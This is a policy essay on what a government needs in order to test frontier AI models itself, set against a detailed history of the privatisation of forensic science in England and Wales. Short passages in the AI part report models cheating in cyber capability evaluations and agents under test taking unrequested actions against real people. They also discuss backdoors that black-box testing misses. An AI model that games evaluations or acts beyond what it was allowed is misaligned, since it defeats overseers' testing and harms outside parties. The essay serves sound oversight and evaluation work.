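# Government capacity to evaluate AI, and what the privatisation of UK forensic science shows about keeping it

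## What a government needs in order to test AI for itself

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In 2023 the UK founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that runs these tests. According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten other countries have since founded similar bodies. They are most concerned with frontier models, the most capable at any given time, because a new one may give a criminal or a hostile state an ability that no earlier model did.

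When a minister has to decide whether such a model is dangerous, most of the people best able to answer work for the company that built it. Companies keep much of what they know about their models secret from competitors, and what is public circulates mainly among specialists. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reports that the White House put together a task force within days of the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models much better than earlier ones at carrying out cyberattacks. Weeks later, the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

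A government can test AI models itself, pay someone else to test them, or trust the developer. England and Wales have long experience of paying others to do forensic science, and the state closed its own forensic laboratory in 2012.

### The steps of an evaluation

To test an AI model, a government first needs access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into how deeply a tester can reach into the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the tester gets. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each fragment of its output, or lets the tester train the model further on chosen data. White-box access covers the whole model, including the numbers it computes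 while producing an answer.

Deeper access to a model lets a tester find more. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in five thousand attempts. A black-box tester may need thousands of runs to see it, while a tester who can read the model's probabilities can often estimate the rate from far fewer. Black-box methods are also unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour), and Charnock and colleagues doubt that even the complete training data would make up for this. Testers also need enough time. In three weeks or less, they can seldom design new methods or rerun the tests that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

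A government also needs people to build the tests. The quickest kind is a set of automatically graded questions, but even for these, AISI wants each question to address a specific risk and be written from the point of view of the kind of user the testers are worried about. It combines such questions with longer tasks or with randomised trials on people. AISI says its first suites, which covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse and several other areas, took thousands of staff hours. IFP expects a finished suite to last for many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, because the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can finish has doubled every few months.

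A model seldom shows its full ability at the first attempt, so testers try to draw it out, a process known as elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that methods range from careful prompts to outside tools. Testers also use scaffolding, software that lets the model work through a long task in many steps, and they have to experiment to find the setup that works best. The version sold to the public blocks many dangerous requests, which hides what the model can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an arrangement that lets the institute, as a trusted tester, disable the developers' filters.

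Running tests at scale costs money, and spending too little distorts the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) an AI agent could use on each task. Around 8% of the tasks in one cyber suite took at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it was allowed at least 30 million. The paper also estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models complete four times out of five. The estimate rose from roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours at 50 million. More computing doesn't help everywhere (on a set of healthcare tasks every model levelled off within its usual budget), but in fields like hacking, a government that spends too little on tests will underestimate what models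 can do and think them safer than they are.

Evaluators also need to check the scores against the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that a pass rate alone hides important differences. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the institute's staff went through 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and found refusals and faults in tool use. Both can look like inability in a table of scores. Passes can mislead too. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

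Finally, a government has to judge the results. If a model completes a task, it can do that task, but if it fails, the tester has learned only that it failed under those conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a lower bound on what the model can do. The minister would like an upper bound, an assurance that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, but no single test supplies one. The best available substitute is an argument that skilled people with good access and a large budget tried hard to get such help from the model and failed. How persuasive that argument is depends on details of method that only another skilled person can assess.

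### Five requirements, and who controls them

To carry out these steps, a state needs skilled staff, access to models, computing power, secure facilities, and the freedom to report what it finds. It has much more control over some of these than others.

Testing depends mostly on staff, who build the tests, draw out the model's abilities and read the transcripts. The state decides whom it hires and what it pays, but AI developers set the going rate. IFP budgets $195,200 in salary for a technical employee of the US government's testing centre, or about $350,000 with all costs. It thinks senior researchers would need more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows. Still, a government can hire quickly. According to AISI (2024), the UK science and technology department had one AI researcher in June 2023. Within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now says it has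 over 100 technical staff.

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill, which may not be enough. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount from press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Both developers and the US government, an ally, can therefore block another government's access. Even reliable access shortly before release may come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stresses that some risks now arise earlier, while a developer is still building the model and using it internally.

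A state can buy only some of the computing power it needs to test AI. A public supercomputer can run models that developers have published for download, as well as the simulated networks that testers use. But a developer generally keeps a closed model on its own servers and lets testers reach it through an interface, so the developer also decides how fast and how often they may query it. Charnock and colleagues note that tight limits on ordinary commercial access can leave testers with too few runs for a statistically sound result.

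Secure facilities protect the developer's secrets and contain the model. A tester with deep access could leak a way round the safeguards or work out parts of the model's design. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing with internet access and without the usual filters took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls, and was ready to resume most of the work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, has since advised testers in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) not to rely solely on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. A government can put all of this in place itself. Good security may also help it get access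 to models, because fear of leaks is one of a developer's better reasons for refusing.

What an evaluator can report depends on the terms under which it got access. Developers use non-disclosure agreements and may ask for redactions. Some of this is reasonable, because a transcript that shows how to defeat a safeguard is itself dangerous. But Charnock and colleagues also list damage to a company's reputation among the risks of sharing more, and the public interest in secrecy is much weaker in that case. Unlike a private evaluator, a state body can use secret intelligence in its tests and brief ministers in private. But it still has to ask the same few companies for the next model, which gives it a motive to soften its public criticism, although AISI did name the models and developers involved in its July incident.

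### Intelligent customers and hollow states

A government's own employees need not do every step of the testing. The UK nuclear industry also uses contractors, but the company that holds a site licence stays responsible for safety however many it uses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires such a company to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as being able to tell when it needs work done, specify the work, set standards for it, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it.

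This requires less than full self-sufficiency. If contractors prepare a safety case (the formal argument that a plant is safe), the licence holder must know enough to check their data and assumptions and to challenge the conclusion, but it need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself. ONR counts some contractors as part of the licence holder's own capability if they work inside the organisation under its rules, though it considers direct employment of competent staff generally the most secure source. If essential work depends on a single contractor, ONR expects a plan for the end of the contract. The guidance draws on past accidents, and ONR says decisions about contractors contributed directly to events including the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

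An intelligent customer of AI evaluations would know to ask how many tokens each attempt could use, who read the transcripts, and whether the developer's filters were on. AISI and its foreign counterparts built a joint exercise in 2025 around the finding that small changes in method can change results a great deal, so a buyer needs to understand the method to judge the results. It is less clear that people can keep this judgement for long without running evaluations themselves. Because the methods change within months, my guess is that their judgement would become outdated fairly soon.

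The opposite condition is called hollowing out. The political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes wrote about it in "The Hollowing Out of the State" (1994), which covers Britain under Margaret Thatcher and John Major, whose governments moved public services out to separate agencies and contractors. Rhodes argued that this fragmentation made it harder to see who was answerable for what, and that a loss of accountability was likely to become a loss of control at the centre. For a technical task, hollowing out means that a state gradually loses the ability to do the task, or even to judge it, after others have taken it over.

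Saward (1997), in *In search of the hollow crown*, disputed this diagnosis, arguing that ministers had chosen these changes and pushed them through, which did not suggest weakness. On Saward's account, hollowing out, if it means anything measurable, means that the core of government has lost capacity, and privatisation offered no strong evidence of that. Saward quotes another political scientist, Majone, for the view that privatisation tends to strengthen a state's capacity to regulate. A government that no longer runs a service can put its effort into setting terms and holding suppliers to them.

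That reply is good for political power but weaker for technical knowledge. A government can exercise great power by closing a laboratory and find ten years later that nobody on its staff can tell a sound result from a poor one. Steering by contract works only while the state remains an intelligent customer, and the contract alone does not keep it one. AI also differs from Rhodes's cases in its starting point, since a department with one AI researcher in 2023 had very little capacity to lose. The danger is that governments never build enough capacity to test AI, or give up what they have only just built.

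### Forensic science as a comparison

Forensic science resembles AI evaluation in several ways. It is specialist testing, most of the people who rely on the results can't check them, and a mistake can convict an innocent person or free a guilty one. It also has few buyers and few sellers. After the state's Forensic Science Service closed, police forces in England and Wales bought tests from private laboratories and did other work themselves. Lord Mair, who chairs the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, writes in The House's *Forensic science in England and Wales is failing the public* that the police are effectively the only buyer, profit margins are very thin, new firms struggle to enter the market, and one company now supplies more than 80% of the forensic science that police forces buy.

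The main difference between the fields is who makes the thing being tested. A forensic laboratory is a provider, an organisation that sells testing to others. It examines bloodstains or fibres that the police collected. It had no part in producing them, and it has no product whose launch depends on the result. An AI developer makes the model, earns money from its release, and has most of the skill needed to test it. AI also has providers, such as Apollo Research, but they too need the developer's permission to examine a model before release, whereas the police hold their own exhibits and can send them to another laboratory if they can find one.

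An AI developer's position is closer to that of a reactor designer than to that of a forensic laboratory. The designer knows more about the reactor than the company that will operate it, at least at first. Even so, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to treat the designer as an external resource, never as part of the operator's own core capability. It also expects the operator to plan how to bring the knowledge it needs in-house as the project advances.

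## The closure of the Forensic Science Service, 1991 to 2012

The Forensic Science Service (FSS) was the state body that examined evidence for police forces in England and Wales. Its origins were in the 1930s, and police did not pay for its work until 1991. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic Science on Trial* (2005), it had seven laboratories, more than 2,500 staff and about 85% of the forensic work that police forces outsourced. The FSS had closed by 2012.

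### From public laboratory to company

In 1991 the FSS became an executive agency, a part of the Home Office (the interior ministry) with its own management, and began charging the police for its services. It merged with the Metropolitan Police laboratory in London in 1996. In 1999 it became a trading fund, so it had to cover its costs with what it earned from customers. Two private companies, LGC and later Forensic Alliance, began to compete with it during the 1990s, but most forces stayed with the FSS, usually without a formal contract. It remained the "preferred supplier" of the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO) until 2002.

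This loyalty became hard to defend after the Local Government Act 1999, which required police authorities to compare suppliers and make them compete. A review of the Metropolitan Police's purchasing criticised its loose arrangement with the FSS, and the force began to buy from all three laboratories. Thames Valley Police gave all its work to Forensic Alliance, whose main laboratory was in its area.

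In 2002 the government commissioned a review from Robert McFarland, who reported a year later that the FSS met most of its targets but that the rules for trading funds put it at a disadvantage. McFarland estimated that a single investment of £20 million to £30 million would keep the business at its existing size. He nevertheless recommended turning the FSS into a government-owned company for 12 to 18 months, and then into a public-private partnership with the state holding a minority of the shares. The Home Secretary, Blunkett (2003), agreed, and warned that without radical change the FSS could lose so much business that it would have to cut research and staff. The trade unions replied that a partnership would move no risk to the private sector, because the government would have to step in if the company failed.

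Ministers then slowed down. In January 2005 a Home Office minister, Baroness Scotland (2005), told Parliament that the company would be a "transitional structure", but also that the government would test its merits in its own right. The committee called the government's presentation of this change misleading and confusing. The Home Office aimed to have the company running by 1 July 2005. It started in December with an £18 million government loan, according to *Forensic science*, James Brokenshire's ministerial statement announcing the closure five years later. No partnership followed, and Brokenshire told the Commons that stopping there had left the FSS in a "halfway house" (Hansard, *Forensic Science Service*, 2012). It had to win tenders against private firms while still carrying the higher costs of a government agency, and its market share fell with every tender.

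### Why income fell faster than costs

A police force could cut its bill from the FSS by going to a rival, doing the work itself, or sending in fewer items. In each case the FSS lost income, but many of its costs remained. It offered a full service 24 hours a day, all year, which it said no competitor could match, and it kept specialists for tests the police seldom ordered. ACPO warned in 2005 that competition might lead laboratories to cut back such services, "which are rarely used but vital when needed". The FSS also did research and kept an archive of old cases. These helped the whole justice system, but no single police force had much reason to pay for them.

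Andrew Miller, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons committee from 2010, suggested in a debate that the FSS's accounts would have looked quite different if governments had put basic research and the archive in a separate budget (Hansard, *Monday 27th February 2012*, 2012). The FSS spent £3 million to £4 million a year on research, and the government expected the archive to cost about £2 million a year to run. The annual loss was £12 million by Miller's reckoning, or £24 million at the rate ministers quoted, so separate funding of £5 million to £6 million would have cut it by between a fifth and a half.

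Much of the rest came from the end of a boom in DNA work. Between 2000 and 2004 the Home Office gave police forces £186 million to expand the national DNA database, and the FSS took on staff. Growth slowed once the police had filled the database, shortly before the new company began trading. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *Forensic Science Provision* (2012) put the market at £175 million in 2008/09 and £138 million two years later. By December 2010 the FSS had about 60% of it. Those figures suggest it was earning roughly £83 million a year from this market, compared with a total turnover of £149 million in 2003–04.

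It is hard to establish how much of the missing work the police had taken in-house. In the mid-2000s forces spent about £210 million a year on their own forensic work, mainly fingerprinting and crime scene examination, and £190 million on outside suppliers. Miller told the Commons that internal spending had generally risen from 2005 to 2011 while outside spending fell, and that the government had not explained the rise satisfactorily. In July 2011 the committee blamed the shrinking market on police forces taking back work they used to buy, and on a national purchasing framework that drove down prices (UK Parliament, *MPs criticise government plans for Forensic Science Service closure*, 2011).

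The government disagreed, arguing in *The Government Response to the Seventh Report from the House of Commons* (2011) that insourcing had had "very little impact", since few forces had opened laboratories for work that private firms also did. But its list of reasons for lower outside spending included "bringing certain processes in house". The two sides could not settle the matter because the Home Office did not collect figures on what forces spent. A few years later, in *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services*, the National Audit Office treated insourcing as one cause alongside budget cuts, lower recorded crime and more careful buying.

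### The government's case and the committee's objections

Brokenshire announced the closure on 14 December 2010. The FSS was losing about £2 million a month and would run out of cash as early as January, although the previous government had given it £50 million from early 2009 to restructure. The police expected to spend less on outside laboratories. An unpublished analysis from that September forecast that the market would shrink from £170 million in 2009 to £110 million in 2015, even before the government's new spending cuts. If ministers did nothing, the company would become insolvent and might stop work in the middle of live cases. Ministers chose an orderly wind-down, with no state interest in a forensic laboratory after March 2012.

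Ministers also said that competition had made forensic results faster and cheaper, and Forensic Alliance had made the same claim about speed in 2005. Private laboratories could do difficult work too. LGC's examination of old evidence formed the core of the case against Gary Dobson and David Norris for the murder of Stephen Lawrence, then one of Britain's best-known unsolved killings. ACPO assured ministers that private laboratories could take on the FSS's work.

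In 2011 the committee disputed the figure of £2 million a month, arguing that the average monthly loss over the year was lower and that the figure left out savings from a restructuring still under way. The Home Office answered that the FSS had lost about £2 million a month in the nine months before the decision. Two years later, *The Government Response to the Second Report from the House of Commons* (2013) applied the same figure to only three months. By then the committee was using an average of £1.6 million for the whole of 2010–11, while Miller had told the Commons that the true figure was £1 million. The Home Office had a fair reason to reject the yearly average, because the wind-down changed income and costs after December, but the shift from nine months to three suggests that ministers had quoted the rate of loss at its worst.

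Closure was also expensive, at about £100 million by the government's estimate. The Labour MP Andy Slaughter asked whether that money could have covered the deficit for years. It would have covered losses of £2 million a month for about four years, or £1 million a month for more than eight. Brokenshire replied that the FSS would probably have been back in the same position within two years. Slaughter's comparison also slightly overstates the case for keeping the FSS open, because part of the £100 million went on its losses during the wind-down.

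Later events mostly support the government's view of the market. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic Science* (2013) includes estimates of the market's size given to MPs in February 2013. The Home Office estimated £80 million to £90 million, while David Richardson, the chief executive of LGC, thought £70 million to £80 million was closer. By either estimate, the market had already fallen well below the level forecast for 2015. The closure may have contributed to the fall. Martin Evison, a professor of forensic science at Northumbria University, suspected that the upheaval among laboratories had made police forces more reluctant to buy from them.

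The committee objected more strongly to how ministers had made the decision. The Home Office had not consulted its own chief scientific adviser or the Forensic Science Regulator, the official who sets quality standards. As far as the committee could tell, it had also not involved the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. It had made no formal assessment of the effect on research. Its main outside adviser was ACPO, which represented the service's customers. The Home Office replied that the problem was commercial and legal, that scientific advisers do not advise on such problems, and that it had taken research into account. The committee accepted that the closure was reasonable if only commercial and legal grounds counted, but held that other grounds counted too.

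The committee had no ready alternative, though. It considered a small public agency that would do research, train scientists, set standards and keep the archive while private firms did the casework. It was not convinced, because it thought research should feed into casework and improve it. The government shared these doubts and refused the committee's request to delay the closure by at least six months.

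When the committee reported again in July 2013, it found that the Home Office had managed the direct costs of the closure well and that no work had gone to private laboratories without accreditation, which is an outside body's confirmation that a laboratory meets a quality standard for a named test. It mainly criticised the government for having no strategy for forensic science and for being slow to recognise the costs that the closure imposed elsewhere in the justice system (UK Parliament, *Forensic science changes could jeopardise criminal justice system*, 2013). The Home Office denied this. It said the police had saved money because other laboratories charged less than the FSS, and it promised a strategy by the end of the year.

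### Staff and experience

By February 2012, about 840 of the FSS's original staff of over 1,000 had left. Another 103 had transferred to the Metropolitan Police under the rules that protect employees when their work moves to a new employer, but none had transferred to a private laboratory under those rules. The FSS suggested that up to 80% of its forensic scientists, and nearer 90% of its researchers, had left the industry. Miller, who passed these figures on to the Commons, cautioned that there were no definitive data.

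A year later Helen Kenny, who had led the FSS branch of the scientists' union Prospect, told MPs that more than half had left the profession. Prospect's *Forensic science under MPs’ microscope* gives insecure jobs at the other laboratories as one reason. The union's written evidence said only 30% of its members were still in forensic science, according to Research Professional News' *Conviction for serious crimes ‘less likely’ following FSS closure* (2013). Prospect had campaigned against privatisation, and none of these figures comes from a published count of where staff went. "More than half" is the most cautious figure and is probably right.

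Gill Tully, a former FSS scientist, told MPs that eight of the London toxicologists, who test for drugs and poisons, had stayed in the profession and 14 had left. Those who left had 240 years of experience between them, an average of about 17 years each. The committee argued that most such people would not come back and that newcomers would lack their training. The Home Office answered that the market would provide any skill the police wanted, and that laboratories had recently hired and trained staff quickly to meet new demand. Rapid recruitment could plausibly meet the demand for routine tests, but it could not quickly replace 17 years of experience in interpreting toxicology results.

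Budget cuts and the earlier decline would have eliminated many of these jobs anyway. The FSS had already lost a large part of its workforce between 2005 and the announcement of its closure. John Manlove, who ran a private laboratory, told MPs that the market was shrinking so fast mainly because austerity had led police forces to screen items before sending them out, or not to send them at all. If the FSS had survived and kept 60% of a market worth £70 million to £80 million, it would have earned less than £50 million a year, a third of its turnover a decade earlier. But the closure forced nearly everyone to leave within 15 months and broke up teams that a smaller FSS might have kept together.

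Those teams mattered most in large cases. During the hunt for a serial rapist around the M25, the motorway that circles London, more than 100 scientists and support staff from five FSS laboratories worked for six police forces. Tully told MPs that the new purchasing system was set up only to buy tests, although someone still had to interpret the results in the context of the case. Richardson, whose company had gained from the closure, agreed that the police increasingly sent laboratories material to analyse without involving them in the case as a whole. The government maintained that forces rarely split a case between laboratories. Tully predicted that more serious offenders would escape conviction, but gave no count of failed cases and did not think the closure was the only cause.

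### Research, training and the archive

Research was already weak before the closure. The Home Office said in 2011 that the FSS's money troubles had limited its capacity for research, as Blunkett had warned they might. Tully described the state of forensic research as "dire" but blamed a lack of funding more than the closure. Niamh Nic Daeid, a forensic scientist at Strathclyde University, told Chemistry World that funding had been pitiful for decades and that the government had wasted the opportunity the closure gave it to develop a research strategy.

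It is unclear whether total research spending fell. Private laboratories reported research budgets for 2011/12 that ranged from thousands of pounds to more than £3 million, so the largest of these budgets was about the same as the FSS's had been. But private firms tended to favour work close to a usable product. Tully was particularly worried about the collection of background data, which helps courts decide how much weight to give evidence but brings companies little profit and academics little prestige. The committee asked the Home Office to find out whether total research investment and published output had fallen. The Home Office refused, arguing that relevant research was spread over too many subjects to measure.

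Even less is known about training. In 2003–04 the FSS gave more than 450 courses, at no profit, to over 50 police forces and other bodies, and its scientists gave free advice by telephone before officers submitted evidence. In 2011 the Home Office pointed out that private laboratories also trained forensic scientists, but this left open who would teach police officers what to collect and what to ask for.

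The Forensic Science Service's archive survived the closure. In May 2011 it held 1.78 million case files, which the police use to reopen unsolved crimes and lawyers use to challenge convictions. The committee urged the government to keep the archive whole, and a public company, Forensic Archive Ltd, took it over with about £2 million a year from the Home Office. The firearms went to the Metropolitan Police and the National Ballistics Intelligence Service, and the drugs database went to the Serious Organised Crime Agency. A database of wood samples no longer exists, but the archive's staff knew of no case that had used it.

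Even so, the archive has been closed to new material since 2012. Private laboratories and police forces store the records of newer cases under different indexing systems. The committee called this "fragmentation by stealth". It proposed a single index as a fallback if the government would not pay for a single archive, but the Home Office rejected both as too costly. The archive also lost the scientists who could explain its contents, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission had to pay private laboratories for help that the FSS had given free of charge. Both changes followed directly from the closure, regardless of what happened to police budgets.

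### Who still knew how the system worked

The FSS had advised ministers and handled most of the casework that the police sent out, so it knew more than anyone, and much more than the Home Office, about what forensic science in England and Wales could do. In 2005 the committee heard of "black holes" in the department's understanding of forensic science, and it proposed an independent council to advise the government once the FSS became a business. In 2011 the committee found that the government had not shown the FSS an analysis of the market in which it was supposed to survive.

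After the closure, the Home Office still did not know how much the police spent on in-house forensic work. It told the committee in 2013 that collecting the figures would place a disproportionate burden on forces, and that it learned enough from regular contact with them and their suppliers. The Home Office had for years fallen short of the nuclear regulator's idea of an intelligent customer, because it relied on the FSS for much of its scientific knowledge and did not build up enough of its own. This mattered more once it no longer had a laboratory to consult.

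The committee also asked what would happen to a private laboratory's records if the company failed. The Home Office replied that such a failure was unlikely and that it had "all the necessary contingencies in place".

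## Falling prices and the failure of Key Forensic Services, 2012 to 2018

In January 2018 Key Forensic Services, one of the three companies that did most of the outsourced forensic work in England and Wales, ran out of money while still working on live criminal cases. Police forces had been paying their suppliers less and less for years before that. The Home Office had called the failure of a private laboratory unlikely.

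### A few buyers and three sellers

Most of the 43 police forces in England and Wales bought forensic work in groups. The Home Office's *Forensics Review* (2019), carried out with police leaders after the collapse, describes five regional groups, the largest with 19 members. The Metropolitan Police and the City of London Police made their own arrangements.

About 90% of the traditional work (everything except digital evidence such as phones and computers) went to Key Forensic Services, Cellmark and Eurofins, which had bought LGC's forensic business in 2017. These companies had few other customers, so the police could largely set the price. Mark Pearse, the commercial director of Eurofins's forensic arm, estimated that only about 5% of its business came from outside the state, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2018). He agreed with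 a committee member that the state was in effect a monopsonist, the only buyer in the market.

Until 2016 the Home Office ran a national framework of standard contracts that police forces could choose to use, and its staff checked suppliers' capacity, speed and finances every month. The National Audit Office found gaps in this monitoring in December 2014. Forces could tell suppliers not to share data with the Home Office, and two estimates of forces' spending on outside suppliers in 2013–14 differed by £11 million. People in the industry also told the auditors that a major supplier might leave the market.

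When the framework expired, the Home Office cut back the team that ran it because it assumed forces would manage their own contracts. In late 2016 the forces put about 75% of the country's police forensic work out to tender at once, according to David Hartshorne, the managing director of Cellmark.

### How the tenders pushed prices down

Hartshorne told the Lords committee that price had risen from about 40% of the marks in a tender to 60% or more. Many police buyers told the Home Office review that nothing distinguished accredited bidders on quality. If all the bidders get the same marks for quality, the cheapest one wins whatever the official weighting. Pearse remembered a tender that gave bidders three sides of A4 to explain their scientific approach to a homicide.

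Police in about half the country bought forensic services from long price lists, with a product code for each small piece of work. One provider claimed there were more than 10,000 codes. Companies bid a price for each code based on the police's estimate of how much work there would be, but the police did not guarantee that amount. The Dyfed-Powys Police and Crime Commissioner's *Physical Forensic Services* describes a later contract in Wales with a "demand driven" value, expected to be £839,000 in the first year.

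Other regions signed longer contracts, often with a single supplier, so a company that lost could be shut out of a region for five to seven years. Pearse called the terms of these contracts "toxic" too. Prices generally did not rise with inflation, although wages and the cost of accreditation did. (Forces in the East Midlands did agree in 2023 to add 26% to a fixed-price contract from 2017, according to the Derbyshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Contract for Service Provision for Forensic Services* (2024).)

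Laboratories also lost money when results were late, through deductions known as service credits. Providers complained that one late case could trigger a heavy penalty, and that some forces held samples back all week and sent them in one batch on Friday. Some police officers admitted that results returned in three days could sit on an investigator's desk for weeks.

The companies accepted these terms because most of a laboratory's costs are fixed. Suppose a test costs £60 in materials and labour, plus £40 as its share of the building, the equipment and the quality system. A laboratory that does the test for £70 loses £30, but if it turns the work down it still has to pay the £40. It is therefore better off taking any price above £60, at least in the short run. But if it prices all its contracts this way, it can't pay its fixed costs and eventually fails. Paul Hackett, who ran Key Forensic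 Services, described much the same choice to the Lords, saying the company would have gone bust 12 months earlier if it had lost the tenders.

### How far prices fell, and what the police gained

Providers told the Home Office review that prices in key areas were 26% to 45% lower in 2017 than in 2013, and 60% to 70% lower than the FSS had charged ten years earlier. The providers wanted higher prices, and the review did not check their figures against invoices. But nobody seriously disputed that prices had fallen a lot, and the government counted lower prices among the benefits of competition.

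The review puts police spending on outside laboratories at £112 million in 2012/13 and the value of the market after the 2016/17 tenders at about £55 million, a fall of 51%. But the two figures come from different sources. The first is from a survey by CIPFA, the public finance accountants' institute, of what forces expected to spend. The review gives no source for the second and urges caution about the spending estimates generally. CIPFA's figures, adjusted for inflation, fell only to £76 million by 2017/18, a drop of 32%. Part of the gap may be digital work, which the three big laboratories did little of. A fall of between a third and a half seems likely.

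Falling prices can explain much of this. If the market shrank by 51% and all prices fell by 26% to 45%, the amount of work fell by only 11% to 34%. This estimate is rough because the years don't match exactly and the price figures cover only some kinds of work. The police also cut spending on outside laboratories more sharply than spending on their own forensic work. On CIPFA's figures, outside laboratories received about a third of forensic spending in 2012/13 but bore more than 70% of the cuts over the next five years.

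The police did get much faster results. Private laboratories returned DNA stains from crime scenes in 2.8 days on average, and 95% of them within five days. A respected European laboratory took 14 days to complete 60% of its cases. In biology casework, which covers blood and other body fluids, the private laboratories finished 95% of cases within 42 days, while the European laboratory took 70 days to finish 60%. Drug analysis was an exception. It took 14 days on average in England and Wales, while the European laboratory finished 60% of cases in 11 days. These figures come from the providers' trade association and cover only one foreign laboratory, but the gap in DNA work is too large to dismiss.

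There is also little sign that the large companies let their standards slip. Gill Tully, the Forensic Science Regulator and a former FSS scientist, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2018 that they had been "extremely compliant" for many years. A chief constable who looked only at price, speed and accreditation would have thought the market was working well.

### The collapse of Key Forensic Services

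On 19 January 2018 Tully warned that falling prices and continuing cuts were reducing essential services. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Continuing cuts to forensic science threaten criminal justice* reported that some police forces had refused to pay for the formal statements that courts require, so scientists had to give expert advice from interim reports. Eleven days later Key Forensic Services went into administration, in which outside insolvency specialists take control of a company that can't pay its debts. It had 261 staff at three sites and an annual turnover of £15.3 million, according to its administrators, Mazars (2018). Its turnover was equivalent to more than a quarter of a £55 million market.

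The Home Office minister Nick Hurd told Parliament in a written answer that about 30 police forces had work with the company and around 2,000 cases were pending (Parallel Parliament, *Key Forensic Services*, 2018). Hackett said the company could not have paid its staff at the end of January. If the staff had stopped work, the police would have had to find other laboratories to finish the tests, and to move the exhibits without breaking the record of who had handled them, which courts rely on. Tully thought the failure could have jeopardised thousands of cases without emergency funding.

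The Home Office and police leaders arranged to keep the company running. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Metropolitan Police, agreed to cover the cost for all the forces until 1 July at the latest, and the other forces were to repay it, according to MOPAC's *Key Forensics Services Limited* (2018). Over about three months, staff completed open cases, archived the records and dealt with the exhibits. The administrators made some of them redundant within weeks of being appointed, as *TheBusinessDesk* reported in *Redundancies made weeks after administrators appointed at forensic firm*. Meanwhile, the managers looked for a buyer, and CorpAcq, a company that acquires other businesses, bought the laboratory out of administration.

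It is unclear how much the police paid for this. MOPAC's decision left the exact amount to later checks. *Key Forensic Services Limited*, MOPAC's reply to a freedom of information request, states that MOPAC held no information on the payments because the National Police Chiefs' Council had managed them. In The Justice Gap's *'I hate to say I told you so but…'*, an opponent of the FSS's closure wrote that the police had been left to find "the millions", but gave no figure. Three months of the company's turnover would be about £3.8 million, so a cost in the low millions is plausible. Part of that would have replaced fees the forces would have owed anyway.

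Mazars, the administrators, described a basically profitable business that had run short of cash while developing new markets, but Hackett, the managing director, told the Lords that it could not survive on its income from police contracts. Hackett had an obvious reason to blame the customers, but the other two companies were also in trouble. Pearse said that Eurofins was losing money on some kinds of forensic work and making single-digit profits on others. Cellmark lost £12 million over 2017 and 2018, according to Forensic Science in Crisis' *2012-2019 Private Forensic Companies in Trouble*. An ill-timed expansion may explain why Key Forensic Services failed first, but low prices better explain why all three were struggling. In November 2018, months after the sale, Hackett said that Key Forensic Services was still losing money.

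The rescue also showed how little anyone knew about the market as a whole. Police told the Home Office review that working out national demand and capacity had taken a long time. They were also organising the retesting of samples from Randox Testing Services at the same time, a toxicology laboratory under police investigation for alleged manipulation of results. The Home Office team that once collected such information every month had shrunk less than two years before.

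### The work that nobody was paying for

A price list covers tests, but a laboratory also has to decide which tests a case needs, show that new methods are reliable, maintain its quality system and train its staff. Providers told the review that they were often paying for this other work themselves. The large companies estimated that accreditation alone added 15% to 20% to their costs, and they complained to the Regulator that they were losing contracts to cheaper firms that had not invested in it.

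Research was especially easy to neglect. Police buyers said they could afford only what they needed immediately. Some assumed that their suppliers were doing research, but admitted that it didn't come up in conversation or in their contracts. Hartshorne said that the companies still developed and validated methods, and that their trade association paid for some joint studies. But this work depended on profits that were disappearing. The review found that long-term partnerships were more likely than other contracts to include research.

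Training also suffered when police forces took simple tests in-house, because this took away the routine work that trainees learn on and that experienced scientists use to keep up their skills. A toxicologist needs about five years to become an experienced reporting scientist, and in 2017 the Regulator counted only 12 people in England and Wales who could report toxicology casework. Hartshorne told the Lords that staff were leaving for better-paid jobs in teaching. Tully said that some people had already lost their jobs once or twice, and that the justice system could not expect them to keep coming back.

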